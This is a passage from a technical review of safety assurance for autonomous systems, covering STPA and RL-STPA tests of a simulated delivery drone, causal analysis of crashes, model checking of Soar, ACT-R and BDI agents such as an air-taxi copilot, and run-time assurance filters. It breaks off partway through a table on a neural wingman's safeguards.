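These entries fit STPA awkwardly. An oversized window is a possible cause of an unsafe action, not a command. Most of the remedies would suit almost any network, whatever it controls. One remedy is to let the network learn from stored experience, but the brake's control structure already includes a buffer for this. No one tested whether the network had a bad window or a bad estimate. The layer-level analysis gives developers a list of things to check, but it does not identify the cause of a particular failure to brake.

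Some engineers have measured the effect of individual layers. Taheri, Chung and Hadaegh (2025), in *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks*, studied a network that helps a spacecraft hold its attitude when its reaction wheels lose power. They make small random changes to the weights of one layer, simulate the spacecraft with and without the changes, and compare the tracking error *e*, which is the distance between the actual and desired state:

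effect of a layer = average |e| with its weights changed − average |e| with its weights unchanged

A negative score means that changing the layer reduced the error. In flight, the controller then adapts the layer with the lowest score. This score is better evidence than a checklist because it connects a layer to the vehicle's behaviour. But it shows where a change would help on average, not the source of the original fault, which is in a wheel and was not caused by any layer.

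### A comparison scored by its designers

Qi and colleagues compared DeepSTPA with Sun, Li and Zio's published analysis of an emergency brake, which used ordinary STPA. They rated STPA as finding hazards and causes "partially" and DeepSTPA as finding them "comprehensively", but rated DeepSTPA higher in cost and difficulty.

Only Qi and colleagues scored the two methods, and their ratings are not based on a count of hazards or a check against known failures. They call the result unsurprising because a diagram with more control actions leads analysts to identify more unsafe control actions. That is true, but some of the additional unsafe control actions could be trivial. A fairer test would follow the US aviation trial of STPA and check both methods against faults that later appeared in the brake.

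### RL-STPA divides the mission instead of the controller

In RL-STPA, Senczyszyn and colleagues look for unsafe behaviour by experiment, because the network's internal workings are unreadable. They divide the mission into phases and evaluate each one separately, with its own test scenes and score. Developers still train the network on the whole mission, since a network trained in pieces might not learn to balance the goals of different phases.

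The analysts then disturb the network systematically. They can add noise to its sensors, hide up to half its field of view, or delay the readings by up to five frames. They can also make the motors respond late or add wind, fog or moving obstacles. For each phase, they record which disturbances lead to unsafe actions. They use the results to limit the conditions in which the system may operate and to change the training, for instance by adding more wind or a penalty for landing too hard. They then repeat the analysis on the new network.

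Senczyszyn and colleagues tried this on a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. The drone must keep at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, fly no faster than 15 metres per second, and deliver within half a metre of the target. They divided its mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. They reported results for obstacle avoidance after 20 million training steps. The drone started on one side of a tree and had to reach a target on the other. They ran each condition 20 times.

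The last column of the table adds the lowest true success rate that is compatible with each result at 95% confidence.

| Condition | Successful runs | Success rate | Lowest compatible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tree, no wind | 20 of 20 | 100% | 86% |
| One tree, 2.25 m/s | 20 of 20 | 100% | 86% |
| One tree, 4.5 m/s | 19 of 20 | 95% | 78% |
| One tree, 9 m/s | 11 of 20 | 55% | 35% |
| One tree, 18 m/s | 8 of 20 | 40% | 22% |
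| Three trees, no wind | 18 of 20 | 90% | 72% |

The fall between 4.5 and 9 metres per second is far too large to be due to chance, and a developer who tested only in still air would have missed it. The difference between 11 and 8 successes, though, could easily be due to chance.

### "Safe" in winds up to 4.5 metres per second

These results do not support Senczyszyn and colleagues' conclusion that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those it was trained in, including obstacles of unchanged size and winds up to 4.5 metres per second.

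For a condition in which every run succeeded, the lowest compatible success rate *p* is the one at which 20 successes in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

p^20 = 0.05

p = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86

So even in still air, the drone might fail to get past one tree in seven. At 4.5 metres per second, where one run had already failed, it might fail at more than one in five. To support a success rate of 99%, the team would need 299 runs with no failures. These are simulated flights past a single tree, so a few hundred more should not have taken much effort.

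Success was also the wrong measure of safety. All 20 runs in still air succeeded, but in some of them the drone came within 0.25 metres of the tree. Senczyszyn and colleagues list violating the minimum separation as a hazard, and their constraints forbid it, so the drone was unsafe by their own standard even without wind. They write that this did not lead to a loss scenario, but a hazard need only lead to a loss under worst-case conditions, such as a branch moving in the wind.

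The operating limit also covers conditions that the tests did not. The published results include no tests that combine wind with three trees. Each test started at a fixed distance from the obstacle, whereas on a real delivery the navigation phase would determine the drone's speed and direction on arrival. A drone could therefore pass the tests for both phases and still crash during the transition between them.

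No tests have been published of the last part of RL-STPA, which feeds the results back into training. Senczyszyn and colleagues added three million training steps at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They did not report how the retrained drone performed. Retraining might well have helped in the wind, but it also produced a new network, which could have become worse at landing. The team would have to repeat the tests for all three phases to find out.

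### Whether the wind is a causal factor

Senczyszyn and colleagues set the wind themselves and used the same single-tree test, so the drop in success is an experimental result and wind counts as a causal factor. They are therefore too modest about wind when they concede that they can identify correlations between conditions and failures but have only a limited causal understanding of the network's decisions.

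Records from real deliveries would be weaker evidence. If operators happened to fly the drone over denser forest on windy days, it would crash more often on those days even if the wind made no difference.

But the team can't decide what to fix just from knowing that wind causes crashes. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute the crashes to a lack of disturbances in training, in which case more training in wind should help. The drone also has no wind sensor, so it may be unable to distinguish a gust from a weak motor, and it might need another sensor more than further training. And a wind of 18 metres per second exceeds the drone's speed limit, so perhaps no controller could do much better and the drone should stay on the ground. The success rates are consistent with all three explanations. The researchers' description of the failures, that the drone avoided the tree with too much or too little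 force, restates the unsafe action, so it doesn't help to choose between them.

A causal factor is most useful for hazard analysis when it identifies something the team can change to prevent the hazard. Showing that the change prevents the hazard requires making it and rerunning the test. The first explanation lacks this evidence because the results after retraining are missing.

### Changing the scene and the actions

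Since 2025, several groups have looked for causes by making such changes. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes general causes, which predict what tends to happen, from actual causes, which explain one particular event. For example, "wind makes the drone crash more often" describes a general cause, but someone investigating a single crash needs an actual cause.

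In one study, a neural network steers a simulated car around obstacles. After a crash, a program removes some of the obstacles and reruns the simulation, looking for the smallest set that reproduces the crash. It must be the same crash, because removing one obstacle may send the car into another. In 32 crashes on tracks with 6 to 15 obstacles, this set typically contained two or three obstacles. With 15 obstacles, trying every combination took a median of 1,152 simulation runs, compared with 399 for a search that tried the likeliest obstacles first.

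An explanation that reproduces a crash may not show how to prevent it. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to cause a crash. Removing obstacle 3 alone does not prevent it, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough, but removing both 1 and 3 does. A team should therefore keep obstacles 3, 5 and 6 and vary everything else if it wants more test cases, but start with obstacles 1 and 3 if it wants to prevent the crash.

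However, removing an obstacle is a crude change. In *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026) instead move obstacles, and assign more responsibility to those that need to move only a little to prevent the crash. In one example, removing any one of five obstacles would have prevented the crash, so the older method scored all five equally. The new scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.90, and the three highest went to the obstacles that were enough to reproduce the crash.

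These methods give much firmer answers than a correlation, but only about the scene, and the network remains a black box. Elimelech and colleagues also hold fixed anything that affects the whole environment, such as the shape of the track. Wind would probably be one of these fixed factors, so their method could identify a tree, but not the wind, as a cause of the drone's crash.

Another option is to change what the network does. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) add small random changes to a controller's actions and learn which patterns raise or lower its total reward. One controller had to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there, but kept letting it tip over in the same direction. The analysis found that more torque the other way near the end would have improved the result. For a simulated table-tennis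 robot, it linked poor results to swinging the arm forward too early. Such findings are close to STPA's unsafe control actions, and also specify a direction and a time. However, they describe patterns in a controller's behavior over many runs and do not explain how the network came to have them.

### Looking for the cause inside the network

An STPA analyst usually asks whether the controller had a false picture of the world or chose badly from a true one. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag et al., 2026) comes closest to answering this question for a trained network. The paper covers robot arms whose networks turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Its method, MIND, separates the network's internal activity into features and names a feature only if it is active almost exclusively when a particular concept is true,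 such as "the gripper will close next".

Suppose the gripper closes before it reaches a bowl. If the feature for closing is active while the feature for "gripper near the bowl" is not, MIND reports a premature decision to close. An error in the network's estimate of the bowl's position would produce the same visible movement.

Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether the features affect behaviour by forcing them to a high value while a simulated robot ran. In the OpenVLA model, this moved the arm in the expected direction for 12 of 14 motion concepts. In another model, π0.5, the arm moved along the expected axis but in the opposite direction. MIND's written diagnostic notes gave the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases, about as often as a simple rule using the same record. Showing that a feature can move the arm also does not show that it caused a given failure.

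Ko (2026), in *From Concepts to Actual Causes*, explains with a small invented example why this last step is difficult. A robot drives at one metre per second towards a person two metres away, and coming within 0.3 metres counts as the incident. The robot's acceleration is:

a = −2h(1 − s) + g

Here *h* is 1 when the robot detects a person, and *s* is a suppressor that blocks braking while a task is active. Whenever the robot's speed falls below one metre per second, the drive *g* speeds it up by four times the shortfall. The suppressor is always on (*s* = 1), so the robot never brakes, and the incident happens after 1.7 seconds.

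An investigator who looks for the concept "person" finds it in *h*, which worked correctly. Switching the suppressor off does not prevent the incident, either for one step or for the whole run. Doing so for one step makes the suppressor look like the cause because it produces full braking at that moment, but the incident still happens a tenth of a second later. When the suppressor is off for the whole run, the drive counteracts the braking as the robot slows. The two forces balance when 2 = 4(1 − v), at half a metre per second, and the robot reaches the person after 3.3 seconds instead.

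Ko resolves this with the theory of actual causality. The investigator switches the suppressor off while holding the drive at zero, its value in the original run. The robot now stops in time, so the suppressor was a cause and the drive was its backup. The team has to fix both. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, likewise warns that locating a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour, partly because other parts of a network can compensate.

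Ko acknowledges that his test relies on a situation that could not occur, because the real controller would never leave the drive at zero while the robot was slowing down. The test also needs a simulator that can replay the incident exactly. Ko has not tried the method on a real robot's network, where the search for backups would cover millions of features.

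## Checking the agent's rules with a model checker

Twenty simulated flights per condition left a lot of doubt about the delivery drone. Engineers can check an agent built from written rules more thoroughly with model checking. They translate the rules into a mathematical model, and a program searches everything the model can do. If it finds no violation of a requirement, this proves that the model meets the requirement. How far the proof applies to the agent depends on the translation, the requirements and the assumptions about the agent's surroundings.

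### Searching every path

In *iFM Keynote 3*, Dennis explains the idea with a robot that has two rules. If the robot believes there is an obstacle, it stops. If it believes there is a path, it follows the path. Each belief can be true or false, which gives four situations.

The robot must always try to stop when it believes there is an obstacle. A tester might try an obstacle and a clear path separately and see the right behaviour both times. A model checker also covers the case where both are present. The rules for stopping and driving then both apply, and the robot may drive on unless the programmer gave stopping priority. Dennis reports that wrong priorities when several events coincide are typical of the errors this approach finds.

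A model consists of states, at least one starting state, and transitions from one state to the next. Engineers write the requirement in temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("always") and F ("eventually") to ordinary logic. For the robot, it is:

G (believes obstacle → tries to stop)

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes a standard way to check such a formula. The checker builds a second machine that accepts only behaviour that breaks the requirement. It then runs this machine in step with the model and looks for behaviour that both allow. If it finds any, it prints a counterexample, a step-by-step route from a starting state to the violation. If no such behaviour exists, the requirement holds for every execution of the model, however long.

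### From a takeoff rule to a state machine

Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues wrote a program that translates Soar rules into the language of the model checker nuXmv (*Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, 2021). They used it on a Soar agent that acts as copilot of an air taxi.

One of the agent's rules proposes the operator "takeoff" when the current state is named takeoff, the flight mode is vertical and the throttle is below 0.9. With shorter variable names, the translation looks like this:

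```
next(operator) = case
    step = run & phase = takeoff & mode = vertical & throttle < 0.9 : takeoff;
    TRUE : operator;
esac
```

The translator has turned the rule's conditions into a guard and its action into an update to a variable. The last line leaves the operator unchanged if the guard is false. Before translating the rules, the translator lists all their variables and possible values and expands Soar's abbreviations. It reduces the decision cycle to two states. In Start, the model checks which rules' conditions hold, and in Run, it applies the selected rule.

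The translator handles priorities much more crudely than Soar does. It records only whether a proposal has a priority, and puts proposals that have one at the top of the list. nuXmv then takes the first line whose guard is true, even where Soar would reach an impasse or pick at random, so it may never check the alternatives.

The published algorithm also has no step for substates. This may matter little for a copilot that follows checklists. But the survey boat's agent spent 20 seconds deliberating in a substate, and the translation would omit that deliberation, which made the turn late.

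### A copilot that has to ask

The air taxi was an AW609 tiltrotor in a flight simulator, with a human pilot in command. In the first of two scenarios, tall buildings make GPS unreliable. The agent detects that the GPS position disagrees with the positions from a laser scanner and an inertial sensor, and warns the pilot, who agrees or disagrees. In the second, a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad. The pilot aborts the landing, the agent suggests another site and explains why, and the pilot accepts it or asks for alternatives.

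The main requirement for the first scenario is that the active sensor stays the same unless the pilot agrees that it is unreliable and another reliable sensor is available.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues checked this in two stages. They first modelled the pilot, the agent and the sensors as components, each with a contract listing assumptions about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. They then used a tool called AGREE to prove nine properties of the human-machine team from the contracts alone. One property is that the active sensor does not change if the pilot disagrees with the warning. Another is that an unreliable sensor can be active only if the pilot disagreed, the sensor became unreliable in the current time step, or no reliable sensor was available in the previous step.

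The pilot's contract requires an answer to every warning in the next time step. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that requirements can't be imposed on a human in this way, and they leave late or missing answers to future work. A busy pilot who does not answer would leave the air taxi flying on a faulty sensor, so the contract excludes one of the more dangerous cases. *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* adds an analysis of the team's safety properties under fault conditions.

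The second stage was to show that the Soar agent fulfils its own contract. The researchers translated the agent and ran 24 queries in nuXmv for the sensor scenario and 26 for the aborted landing. One query checked whether the throttle ever exceeds 1.0, and another checked whether the agent always eventually marks the GPS as unreliable once its error passes the limit. The longest execution for a query took 67 steps in the first scenario and 140 in the second.

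nuXmv has no knowledge of flight, so the researchers added a template of inputs based on the simulator, including how altitude depends on throttle. Without it, the checker produced counterexamples that the researchers had not intended to allow. In one, the air taxi stayed on the ground at full throttle, and it is reasonable to exclude this when checking the agent's rules. In another, the sensors went wrong but recovered before the agent had diagnosed the problem. That could easily happen when an air taxi flies out from behind a building, so it would have been better to keep this case and check what the agent does.

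### Nine mistakes

The work turned up nine errors, which the table gives in shortened form.

| Where the error was | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| Agent design | The agent had no rule for the pilot's agreement or disagreement, because the interface software handled it |
| Agent design | No rule covered a throttle setting of exactly 0.9, and the throttle went above 1.0 |
| Agent design | The agent missed the pilot's choice after an aborted landing |
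| Agent design | The agent did not reset the "abort landing" flag after dealing with it |
| Agent design | The agent did not check that the new sensor was reliable before recommending a switch |
| Translation | The translator included a Soar variable that it should have left out |
| Translation | The translator declared some decimal variables as whole numbers |
| Agent requirements | Misplaced brackets affected the choice of recommended sensor |
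| Operator requirements | The pilot's choice of landing site came one time step too late |

The throttle error is the same kind of gap as the one in Newell and Simon's thermostat, which has no rule for exactly 70 degrees. A person can easily overlook a missing "or equal to", and a test would reveal it only if the throttle happened to stop at the uncovered value.

The unchecked sensor is the most worrying of the nine problems, because the agent could recommend replacing one bad sensor with another. This flaw breaks the second half of the main requirement, yet the corresponding nuXmv property passed because it requires only that the agent not change sensors until one is faulty and the pilot agrees. It does not require the new sensor to be reliable. The researchers noticed the problem when they compared the requirements in the team model with the translated agent. They concede that the two versions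 of the requirement do not match exactly, partly because they designed the agent and the team model in parallel.

They also found that the agent repeated some operations because its commands took time to reach the rest of the software. They fixed this by storing a copy of each command until it took effect.

These results came from model checking, simulation and document comparison. The study therefore shows that the whole process finds real errors, but not how many of them ordinary testing would have missed.

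### When everything passes

The wrongly declared variables were a more serious problem than they appear in the table. Soar programmers do not state whether a variable holds a whole number, a decimal or a word, so the translator has to infer this from the rules. It inferred the wrong type for the air-brake variable, and the model checker passed all the properties that should have failed.

The mistake probably left the model with no valid executions. Suppose the model declares the air brake as a whole number, but a rule requires its next value to be 0.5. No next state can satisfy both, so the execution cannot continue. If this happens in every execution, the model has none left, and any statement about "every execution" is true, so the checker would accept both that the throttle always stays below 1.0 and that it always goes above 1.0.

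Bhattacharyya and colleagues became suspicious because the properties passed immediately. Checking a larger model might have taken an hour and produced the same meaningless result, which would have looked more convincing.

The queries about whether the agent could reach a certain state would not have been a reliable safeguard against a broken model. They use the operator F, which requires every execution to eventually reach the state, so they also pass when the model has no executions. A better precaution is to check a few properties that should fail, such as "the air taxi never leaves the ground", because a pass would show that the model is broken.

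### Clocks and memory

The nuXmv model represents time in steps rather than seconds, so it cannot show whether the agent acts in time. *Formal Assurance for Cognitive Architecture Based Autonomous Agent* describes an earlier approach that translates Soar agents for Uppaal, a model checker for state machines with clocks. Each Soar rule becomes a small, separate state machine, and a scheduler triggers the ones whose conditions hold.

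The researchers tried this on a copilot agent with 15 rules for handling an engine failure during takeoff. The translator supported only two of Soar's twelve kinds of preference, but the check still exposed an error. The programmers had made the agent increase a counter to avoid an impasse when nothing was happening, but had set no upper limit, and Uppaal reported that the counter went out of range. In the flight simulator, something had always happened before the counter got that high. Testers seldom simulate long periods in which nothing happens, so they could have missed the error for years.

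Work on checking ACT-R models began because psychologists use them to test theories of human thought, and a programming error can make a good theory look wrong. In *But does it really do that?*, Langenfeld, Westphal and colleagues (2018) checked a model of how people reason about statements such as "a is to the left of b". Two of its rules were so similar that typing "p2" instead of "p1" in one of them would leave the model stuck on certain inputs.

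Bounded model checking turns all executions up to a fixed length into one logical formula, and a solver searches for a solution that breaks the requirement. Using this method, the solver proved that the model could not get stuck in its first six transitions. It then checked all 16 combinations of two statements and found one for which the model had the wrong arrangement in memory. Each check took a fraction of a second.

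*On Formal Verification of ACT-R Architectures and Models*, by Langenfeld, Westphal and Podelski, presents a later, more complete version in Uppaal and measures how it scales. A model that adds numbers by counting took 255 seconds to check with 1,000 facts in memory and 999 counting steps. A version with 1,000 rules took 12 seconds. A published psychological model with about 40 rules took 0.146 seconds, which is fast enough for a programmer to run the check after every change.

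However, they translated the rules by hand and assumed perfect memory, in which any matching fact can be retrieved after a fixed delay. In ACT-R, retrieval times vary and retrieval can fail, so a proof that assumes perfect memory cannot rule out a late or missing command.

### Checking the program itself

Researchers on belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents have found a way to avoid most of the translation. A BDI agent chooses an intention to carry out based on its beliefs about the world and its desires, or goals. In the language Gwendolen, the programmer writes plans, each with a guard that must be true before the agent can use the plan.

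The model checker for these agents, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), checks the agent's program itself instead of a separate model of it. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) explains that the agent's interpreter runs on top of Java PathFinder, a tool that follows every possible path through a Java program. If the environment is also written in Java, AJPF can check the agent and its environment together.

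*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends BDI agents partly for this reason. AJPF checks the same code that the agent will run, which removes the kind of translation error that made the air-taxi properties pass, although the engineers still have to model the environment. The check happens before operation, so it does not slow the agent down.

AJPF can check properties about an agent's beliefs, such as the 2026 paper's example that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location. A robot with a faulty position sensor could satisfy this property while in the wrong place. Milstar's flight control software would have had a similar problem, since it steered correctly according to a false roll rate. Engineers therefore have to verify the sensors and the rest of the system too. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular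 Robotic Systems* (2022) verifies the system piece by piece and uses AJPF only for the part that makes high-level decisions. *Safe-ROS* (2025) applies AJPF to a BDI agent whose only job is to keep a robot safe.

### What a proof covers

The air-taxi proof covers the agent's rules as the translator represented them, for inputs that fit the template. It does not cover the Java software that calculates sensor errors and routes, or the Soar program itself.

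The check also assumes that the agent does not learn. Bhattacharyya and colleagues left learning to future work, and a new chunk (a rule the agent learns) would not be in the model they checked. Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020) assume in *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* that a BDI agent needs checking again whenever a changed action alters its plans, although they hope to identify exceptions. Bhattacharyya, Eskridge and colleagues propose a workaround in *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents*, which is to let the agent learn offline and verify its new rules before use.

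Recent work has started to fill some of the other gaps. According to Soar's *Publications*, a 2026 paper by Ganeriwala and colleagues presents a translation from Soar to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. PRISM could suit Soar well because Soar sometimes chooses at random. In principle, it could also calculate the probability that the agent chooses wrongly, which was missing from the truck's fault tree. But engineers would first have to supply realistic probabilities for events in the yard.

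*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) learns a state machine from a cognitive model of a human operator instead of translating the model's rules one by one. It then uses the state machine to design a controller that shares tasks with the operator. If a simulation contradicts the result, the method revises both the state machine and the controller. Because the state machine is an approximation, the reliability of any proof about it depends on those simulations.

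### Are readable rules easier to assure?

Advocates of cognitive architectures often argue that the architectures' rules are easier to verify than a neural network. Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath write in *Compositional Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* that networks are hard to analyse because they can have millions of parameters, usually lack a formal specification, and can be affected by small changes in the environment.

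Rules have a clear advantage on the first point, particularly when a check finds an error. The throttle error came from one comparison in one condition, which an engineer could correct before running the check again. A counterexample for a neural network gives developers an input that the network handles badly, but no line to correct, so they may have to retrain it.

This advantage shrinks as the agent's surroundings become more complicated because of state explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possible states. Suppose a model of the survey boat places each nearby vessel in one of 100 squares with one of eight headings. One vessel then has 800 possible states. Three vessels together have 800^3 = 512 million, and four have about 410 billion, not counting the contents of the agent's memory.

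Model checkers such as nuXmv reduce the problem by representing large sets of states as formulas instead of listing each state, though this does not always help enough. *Exploring and Evaluating Interplays of BPpy with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested one such technique on programs that respond to events. The technique performed very well with few events, but the time it needed rose sharply as the number of events grew. Langenfeld and colleagues saw only roughly linear growth in their counting model, but that model does not include several vessels moving independently.

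*Can Proof Assistants Verify Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025) suggests proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle as an alternative to model checking for systems with many agents. These programs check a mathematical proof instead of searching through states, so one proof could cover any number of vessels. Somebody has to construct the proof, whereas a model checker searches automatically.

Translation is a smaller obstacle, because researchers can improve it. A 2021 study of unmanned aircraft included a proof that its translation from Soar to Uppaal was correct. *An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R* (2017) gives a mathematical definition of the core of ACT-R and a sound and complete translation of it. The air-taxi translator would need similar work and full support for Soar's preferences and substates.

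Missing requirements are a harder problem, and readable rules do little to solve it. The air-taxi agent classifies a sensor as reliable if its position estimate is close enough to at least one other sensor's. Suppose the inertial sensor regularly corrects itself using GPS, as many do. If the GPS estimate drifts, the inertial estimate may drift with it. The two would still agree, and the agent would classify the laser scanner as unreliable even though it was the only accurate one. The pilot might then agree to stop using the scanner.

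Every rule would have worked as written, and the agent would still meet the requirement about changing sensors. A model checker would find this problem only if someone had written a requirement about the air taxi's true position and included the shared error in the model. STPA analysts would be more likely to notice it, because they ask how the agent's information about the world could be wrong.

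## Designing the architecture so that safety can be shown

Model checking and STPA both analyze the agent as its developers built it. A team can also design the software so that the intelligent part cannot cause a mishap whatever it decides, and the team has to prove only a small, simple part safe. Engineers have proposed ways of doing this for cognitive systems since at least 2000. The proposals differ mainly in how much they rely on the agent's intelligence for safety.

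### Remove it, interlock it or withdraw

In autumn 2000, members of a safety-engineering mailing list at the University of York, including Leveson, were discussing automated highways and computer-controlled cars. Ken Frith asked how anyone could give satisfactory assurance for a system that changes itself as it learns. Harper, a doctoral researcher at the University of the West of England, replied with a paper, *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications*.

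The paper mainly argues that structured and formal methods help developers define a system, but not decide what system to define. With a formal method, developers can start from a specification whose behaviour they already know to be satisfactory and turn it into code without adding errors. They cannot learn from the method alone whether a correctly built system behaves acceptably. Harper regards intelligence as a property of behaviour, so these methods do not capture it. The paper contrasts intelligent agents with TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system in airliners. The TCAS II specification starts from a model of how aircraft avoid each other, but developers of an intelligent agent have no comparable theory.

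Later work has partly addressed this. Model checkers for agent programs examine behaviour, and the work on the air-taxi copilot found that the throttle could exceed its limit, but only after someone had recognised that the throttle mattered.

Harper also gave advice, collected from others on the list, to teams that had to put AI into a safety-critical system at the time:

1. Redesign the system to do without the AI.
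2. If the customer refuses, isolate the AI or interlock it with conventional components, using an ordinary hazard analysis.
3. If no reasonable interlock exists, withdraw from the project.

Withdrawing may be less extreme than it sounds. One contributor, Peter Ladkin, argued that professional codes already oblige engineers to tell a customer when the state of the art cannot meet the contract's requirements. Most later proposals develop the interlock.

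### A certified part and a strategic part

In 2007, researchers in Germany proposed building the interlock into the cognitive controller itself. They reasoned that nobody can know in advance how a system that perceives, learns and decides for itself will behave, so analysing its specification and implementation, as engineers do for conventional software, is not enough. Their controller has an operational part, which provides certified safety, and a strategic part, which works out safe strategies. The strategic part uses models of how the plant moves, safety specifications adapted to the situation, and what it has learned about dangerous scenarios.

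This goes further than Harper's interlock because the agent's intelligence also contributes to safety. In the driverless freight-yard truck, the operational part might enforce the stopping distance. The strategic part might learn that workers step out from behind the containers at the end of a shift, and choose another lane then. If it learns this pattern poorly, the truck should at worst brake more often than necessary.

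That holds only if the operational part can keep the truck safe under any strategy, however poor. Developers would also have to keep the adapted specifications out of the operational part. If the strategic part could shorten the stopping distance that the operational part enforces, the certificate would depend on what the truck had learned.

### Bounding an unmanned vessel's decisions

Dreany's (2018) George Washington University dissertation, *Safety Engineering of Computational Cognitive Architectures within Safety-Critical Systems*, applies a related idea to an unmanned surface vessel controlled by a cognitive architecture. Dreany joins the architecture to a decision-support model that combines tools for weighing several criteria with expert systems, fuzzy logic, machine learning and genetic algorithms. The model is meant to find a set of key safety parameters that engineers can assess,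 and to bound the decisions associated with them. The research setting includes simulation and a real maritime environment.

Unlike an interlock, which acts on a command after the agent has chosen it, Dreany's bounds apply to the decision itself. On the survey boat, one bounded parameter might be the predicted distance to the nearest vessel. A bound of 200 metres would exclude any manoeuvre predicted to bring the boat closer than that before the agent selected it, so the agent could choose a better one while there was still time.

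A bound inside the agent can also fail because it normally depends on the agent's beliefs. If working memory holds an old position for the ferry, the predicted distance is wrong and the bound can allow a dangerous manoeuvre. Engineers could verify a fixed limit of 200 metres fairly easily, but if machine learning or a genetic algorithm helped to set it, they would have to assure that method too. A team whose main aim was to show safety would do better to set the limits by hand and use these tools only to suggest which parameters need limits.

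### Checking the certificate while the system runs

A certificate covers a system under stated conditions, and an autonomous system may leave them. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018), Fisher, Collins and colleagues point out that certification commonly assumes a finite set of hazards that engineers can identify beforehand and that will not change during the system's life. They doubt that this is true of complex autonomous systems. They propose that the system check for itself whether it is still within the bounds under which it was certified, but they do not expect it to issue itself a new certificate.

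The check uses two models. The safety model comes from the certification process and contains the safety case's assumptions, expectations and mitigations. The self model describes the system's components and how each should behave. An agent compares both models with what is happening and takes remedial action if the system is leaving its certified bounds or is in danger of doing so.

Suppose the self model gives a sensor's normal rate as 20 updates a second and the rate drops to 10. The agent can conclude that the sensor is faulty, tell the operator, rely on other sensors or change the mission. Fisher and colleagues note that a sensor that sends wrong data at the right rate is harder to detect. The agent then needs a description of what the data should look like.

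This would have helped the survey boat in heavy seas, when its turns took 55 seconds instead of 40. An agent that timed its own turns could notice the difference and slow down before it next met a ferry. It would not help with the tug and barge joined by a cable. If nobody thought of tow cables during the hazard analysis, the safety case contains no assumption about them for the agent to check against what it observes.

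The self model can also be wrong about the system. Sanz, Bermejo and colleagues suggest in *Ontologies as Backbone of Cognitive Systems Engineering* that engineers could reduce this risk by transforming the models they use to design a system into the models it uses while running. They would base both on an ontology, a formal set of concepts that the engineers and the system share. This should prevent copying errors, but a mistake in the engineering model would go straight into the self model.

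### Run-time assurance step by step

Run-time assurance needs no model of the agent at all. It treats the agent as a source of commands that may be wrong, and checks each command just before it reaches the machine. It works like this:

1. Engineers define the limits that the system must never cross, such as a minimum distance.
2. They work out the safe set, which contains only those states from which the system can still avoid crossing a limit.
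3. While the system runs, the monitor repeatedly reads the current state and the agent's command.
4. It predicts whether the command would take the system out of the safe set.
5. It passes a safe command on unchanged, and replaces or modifies an unsafe one.

The second step matters because a system can be within its limits and already doomed. Suppose the truck must stay at least 2 metres from people, is travelling at 5 metres per second, and can brake at 2.5 metres per second squared. It needs 5 metres to stop. If *d* is the distance to a person who is standing still and *v* is the truck's speed, its margin *h* is:

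h = d − 2 − v² / (2 × 2.5)

The truck is in the safe set while *h* is zero or more, which at this speed means it is at least 7 metres from the person. At 6.5 metres it is still outside the 2-metre limit, but even with full braking it will come within 1.5 metres of the person.

The monitor can then intervene in several ways. A switching monitor leaves the agent in control until the truck is about to leave the safe set, then carries out a planned manoeuvre such as full braking. It returns control when the danger has passed. A latched monitor keeps control for longer, until stated criteria are met. A filter intervenes earlier, changing the agent's command only as much as needed to keep the truck in the safe set.

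One simple filter requires that the margin never shrink faster, in metres per second, than its current size in metres:

rate of change of h ≥ −h

For the truck, this sets an upper limit on the acceleration *u*:

u ≤ 2.5 × (h / v − 1)

Suppose the agent asks to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared. Each row of the table is a separate case in which the truck is travelling at 5 metres per second. Negative numbers mean braking.

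| Distance to the person | Margin *h* | Highest acceleration allowed | Command the filter sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 8 m | 1.5 | 1 |
| 12 m | 5 m | 0 | 0 |
| 9.5 m | 2.5 m | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| 7 m | 0 m | −2.5 | −2.5 |

If the agent had commanded full braking at 12 metres, the filter would have passed the command unchanged. The filter's calculation does not depend on why the agent commanded acceleration, so the agent could run on hand-written rules, chunks or a neural network. This makes the method especially attractive for cognitive architectures, because engineers verify a few lines of arithmetic instead of a million combinations of rules.

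The older Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller with a simple, trusted one and switches between them. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies it to autonomous systems that use deep learning.

### A neural wingman with three safeguards

In 2022, Hobbs and colleagues applied STPA to run-time assurance itself, for a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. In the test, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. The wingman would be an X-62 VISTA or a Learjet, both of which can imitate the handling of other aircraft, and it would carry a safety pilot.

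The test has three safeguards:

| Safeguard | What it watches | What it does |
|---|---|---|
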